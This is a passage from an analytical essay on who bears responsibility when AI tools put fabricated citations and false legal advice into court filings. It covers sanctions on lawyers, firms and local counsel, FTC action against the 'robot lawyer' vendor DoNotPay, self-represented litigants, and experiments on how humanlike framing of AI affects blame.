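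Reviewing a document does little to reveal the cases it omits, so Williams concludes that review cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle". This conclusion is too strong for the New York model rule, but it fairly criticizes relying on review to satisfy the wider duty of competence. The New York City Bar Association's advice to supplement AI research with human research addresses omitted cases more directly.

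Fines may not be enough to make lawyers check. In the earlier example, reading the 12 cases cited in a brief took six hours, which is worth $1,800 at $300 an hour. With a $5,000 fine, a lawyer who skips the reading loses money on average only if the chance of being fined is above 36%, and the actual chance is surely far lower. Publicity and the threat to a lawyer's licence add a lot to the penalty. Even so, after more than two years of fines and news coverage, the Kansas court called the growth in such cases "staggering".

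The best argument for the present system is that the lawyer is better placed to check than anyone else. The lawyer knows the facts, has legal training, chose the tool and usually has access to a legal database. A vendor can check whether a cited case exists, but may not know the facts of the dispute, such as that a tenant left a month before the lease ended. Opposing lawyers found the errors in both *Lexos* and *Leiske*, but their clients had to pay for that work, and some opposing parties have no lawyer or never appear. If judges did the checking, they would have to repeat research that the parties are supposed to do for them.

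This is a good reason to make lawyers responsible, but it does not show that their review catches enough errors. A vendor that blocks nonexistent citations protects every customer, including those who would not have checked. A court could also require lawyers to attach or link to each cited opinion. These measures would support the lawyer's duty without replacing it. The case for making the user responsible is much weaker for a tenant without a lawyer, who may be the only person available to check but is not well placed to do it.

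### Signers, supervisors and local counsel

When a court filing contains an AI error, judges usually look first at the people who signed it. In *Lexos*, the Kansas court divided the penalties according to each lawyer's part in the failure.

| Role in *Lexos* | What the lawyer did | Penalty besides public admonishment |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Used ChatGPT, checked nothing and told nobody | $5,000 fine; lost permission to appear in the case; had to report himself to regulators |
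| Lead lawyer, who also managed the firm | Never read the briefs | $3,000 fine; had to set up checking procedures at the firm |
| Supervising lawyer | Assigned an associate, went on holiday and never read the briefs | $3,000 fine |
| Local counsel | Read the briefs but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Associate | Drafted and edited parts, but did not check the drafter's research | None |

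The amounts also reflect how the lawyers behaved afterwards. Cooper admitted that he should have checked, and gave up acting as local counsel for visiting lawyers for a year. The two lawyers who had read nothing accepted no responsibility, arguing that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it.

Local counsel are lawyers admitted where a case is heard who file papers for colleagues from elsewhere. Courts rely on local counsel to vouch for lawyers the court does not know, but the penalties local counsel face vary. In a Delaware federal case over a last-minute brief, reported by Law360, the magistrate judge found local counsel in breach but did not fine him. Cooper, who had also received the drafts on the day they were due, had to pay $1,000. In *Withers*, the judge sanctioned local counsel on both sides. All three judges expected local counsel to check what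 they filed, but a lawyer asked to file a colleague's brief the same day cannot predict the penalty from these cases.

Admitting AI errors quickly seems to help. In August 2026 Judge Choe-Groves, hearing another patent case in Delaware's federal court, imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had quickly disclosed the AI errors in a joint brief. Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found bad faith in a lawyer who tried to hide that AI had caused errors in three filings. That lawyer had to pay $2,500 and file a declaration in every case in which he appears.

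In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a worse response by a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office. After the court questioned fabricated quotations in a filing, the lawyer blamed a draft filed by mistake and did not mention AI. The original error may have been careless, but the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

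Clients can suffer too. In *Lexos*, the court struck out the false authority, which left the client's corrected brief with only three of its original case citations. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that in *Ader*, a New York case, the court made both the clients and their lawyer compensate the other side for the delay caused by fake quotations. A client harmed this way may be able to sue the lawyer for negligence, but would have to prove that the error caused a loss.

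### When the firm pays

A Delaware Court of Chancery rule makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its lawyers and staff unless there are exceptional circumstances. In *Leiske*, Will therefore ordered both the signer, Richard Rollo, and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

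Brinsa reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. In November 2026, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that she found a lack of care.

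Will spared the firm because she accepted its AI policy and training as exceptional circumstances. The policy, adopted in July 2025, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training. The managing lawyer in *Lexos* was helped less by his firm's ban on AI. The ban came with no training, enforcement or checking procedure, and it did not bind lawyers from other firms who worked on the same briefs.

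The Delaware outcome gives firms a reason to train people, which they might lack if they were liable whatever they did. But it also illustrates Williams's complaint that institutions accept procedures in place of evidence that they work. The firm's AI specialist had taken and taught the training, and it didn't stop him. A stricter court could ask whether the firm had any step that would have held the brief until someone had opened the cited cases, and give less weight to a policy that only tells people to be careful.

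### Vendors and "robot lawyers"

Vendors rarely appear in these rulings, even when the faulty tool was made for law. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut sanctioned a lawyer $500 over fabricated citations from Descrybe.AI, an AI legal research tool. A lawyer in that position could try to recover the money from the vendor, but would have to explain why they had skipped a check that their own duties required. Vendors also commonly use their terms to tell customers to verify the output and to limit what customers can claim.

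The clearest action against a vendor concerned its advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to judge the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The final order, announced in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

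The FTC treated "robot lawyer" as a claim about performance that the company could not support, and it did not have to prove that the phrase made anyone rely on a particular wrong answer. Describing a tool in human terms is therefore risky for a vendor even if it has little effect on reliance, as several experiments suggest.

The same title for an AI product may be lawful in one market and deceptive in another, because the FTC considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand a claim. A law firm buying an "AI associate" knows that it is software, while a tenant who pays $20 for an "AI lawyer" might expect professional-quality advice.

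Other legal challenges claim that chatbots practise law without a licence. States forbid this, and practising law usually includes advising someone on their own case. An Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay on this basis, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that the company harmed it. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI with a more concrete claim of harm. It alleged that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed lawyer by helping a woman try to reopen a dispute she had already settled, and that the insurer had to answer a long series of filings as a result. OpenAI could reply that the woman decided what to file.

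Some of these laws depend on how a product is described. Texas excludes legal software from its definition of practising law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, instead proposed making chatbot owners liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the owners had told users that they were talking to a machine. The Princeton thesis on warnings gives some support to the New York approach, since the warnings it tested did not significantly reduce people's reliance on a chatbot's legal advice.

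In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They allow compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. Someone who loses a deposit or a contract claim because of bad AI advice will therefore have to seek compensation under other laws.

### People without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants in New York have the same signing duties as lawyers, including under the model rule, but they do not answer to a disciplinary body. Judges are often more lenient with them for a first violation. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, decided in April 2025, a self-represented man had cited nonexistent authority in a request for documents. One of the real cases he cited concerned a motion to dismiss, not document requests (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). Will, who also decided this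 case, warned him but imposed no sanction. She required a certificate about AI use with every later filing and said that further breaches could lead to fines or dismissal. Ropes & Gray describes a similar decision from November 2025, in which a Delaware magistrate declined to sanction a self-represented plaintiff whose filings appeared to be AI-generated, partly because hallucinations had not been clearly shown.

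Guidance for English judges, updated in October 2025, notes that people without a lawyer rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's legal information and may not know that it makes mistakes. It suggests that judges ask these people what checks they have made and remind them that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

This leniency seems fair, because Rule 11 and its state equivalents require an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, and a tenant may not have access to a legal database. However, it only protects people from punishment. A judge who excuses someone for citing an invented case will still decide the dispute without that case, and a tenant who relied on a chatbot's false account of the law can lose their home without being sanctioned.

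### Whether humanlike framing shifts blame

Courts keep responsibility with people and companies, but clients, colleagues and jurors might blame a tool more if it seems human. Some experiments support this. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein and colleagues (2020) found that people who saw an AI as more human assigned it more responsibility for a painting. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool also changed how participants divided responsibility among the people involved. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing if they thought it had a humanlike mind.

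An older driving experiment suggests the opposite. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator, where they all had an accident that was another driver's fault. People trusted a self-driving car more and blamed it less if it had a name, a gender and a voice. Zhang and colleagues' participants were similarly forgiving of a humanlike AI lawyer that gave no useful answer. Perhaps human features make people more forgiving when a tool merely fails or is in an accident it didn't cause, but quicker to blame it when it seems to have done something wrong.

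Changing only the wording may have less effect. Hou and colleagues asked people who is responsible for harm caused by AI, and found no clear sign that humanlike language in articles changed their answers. None of these experiments concerned a lawyer who had failed to check a document, so they do not show whether a client would forgive a lawyer more readily for trusting an "AI associate". They also do not cover lawyers' own sense of responsibility, which Hüholt's delegation experiment suggests AI could weaken.

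In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars.
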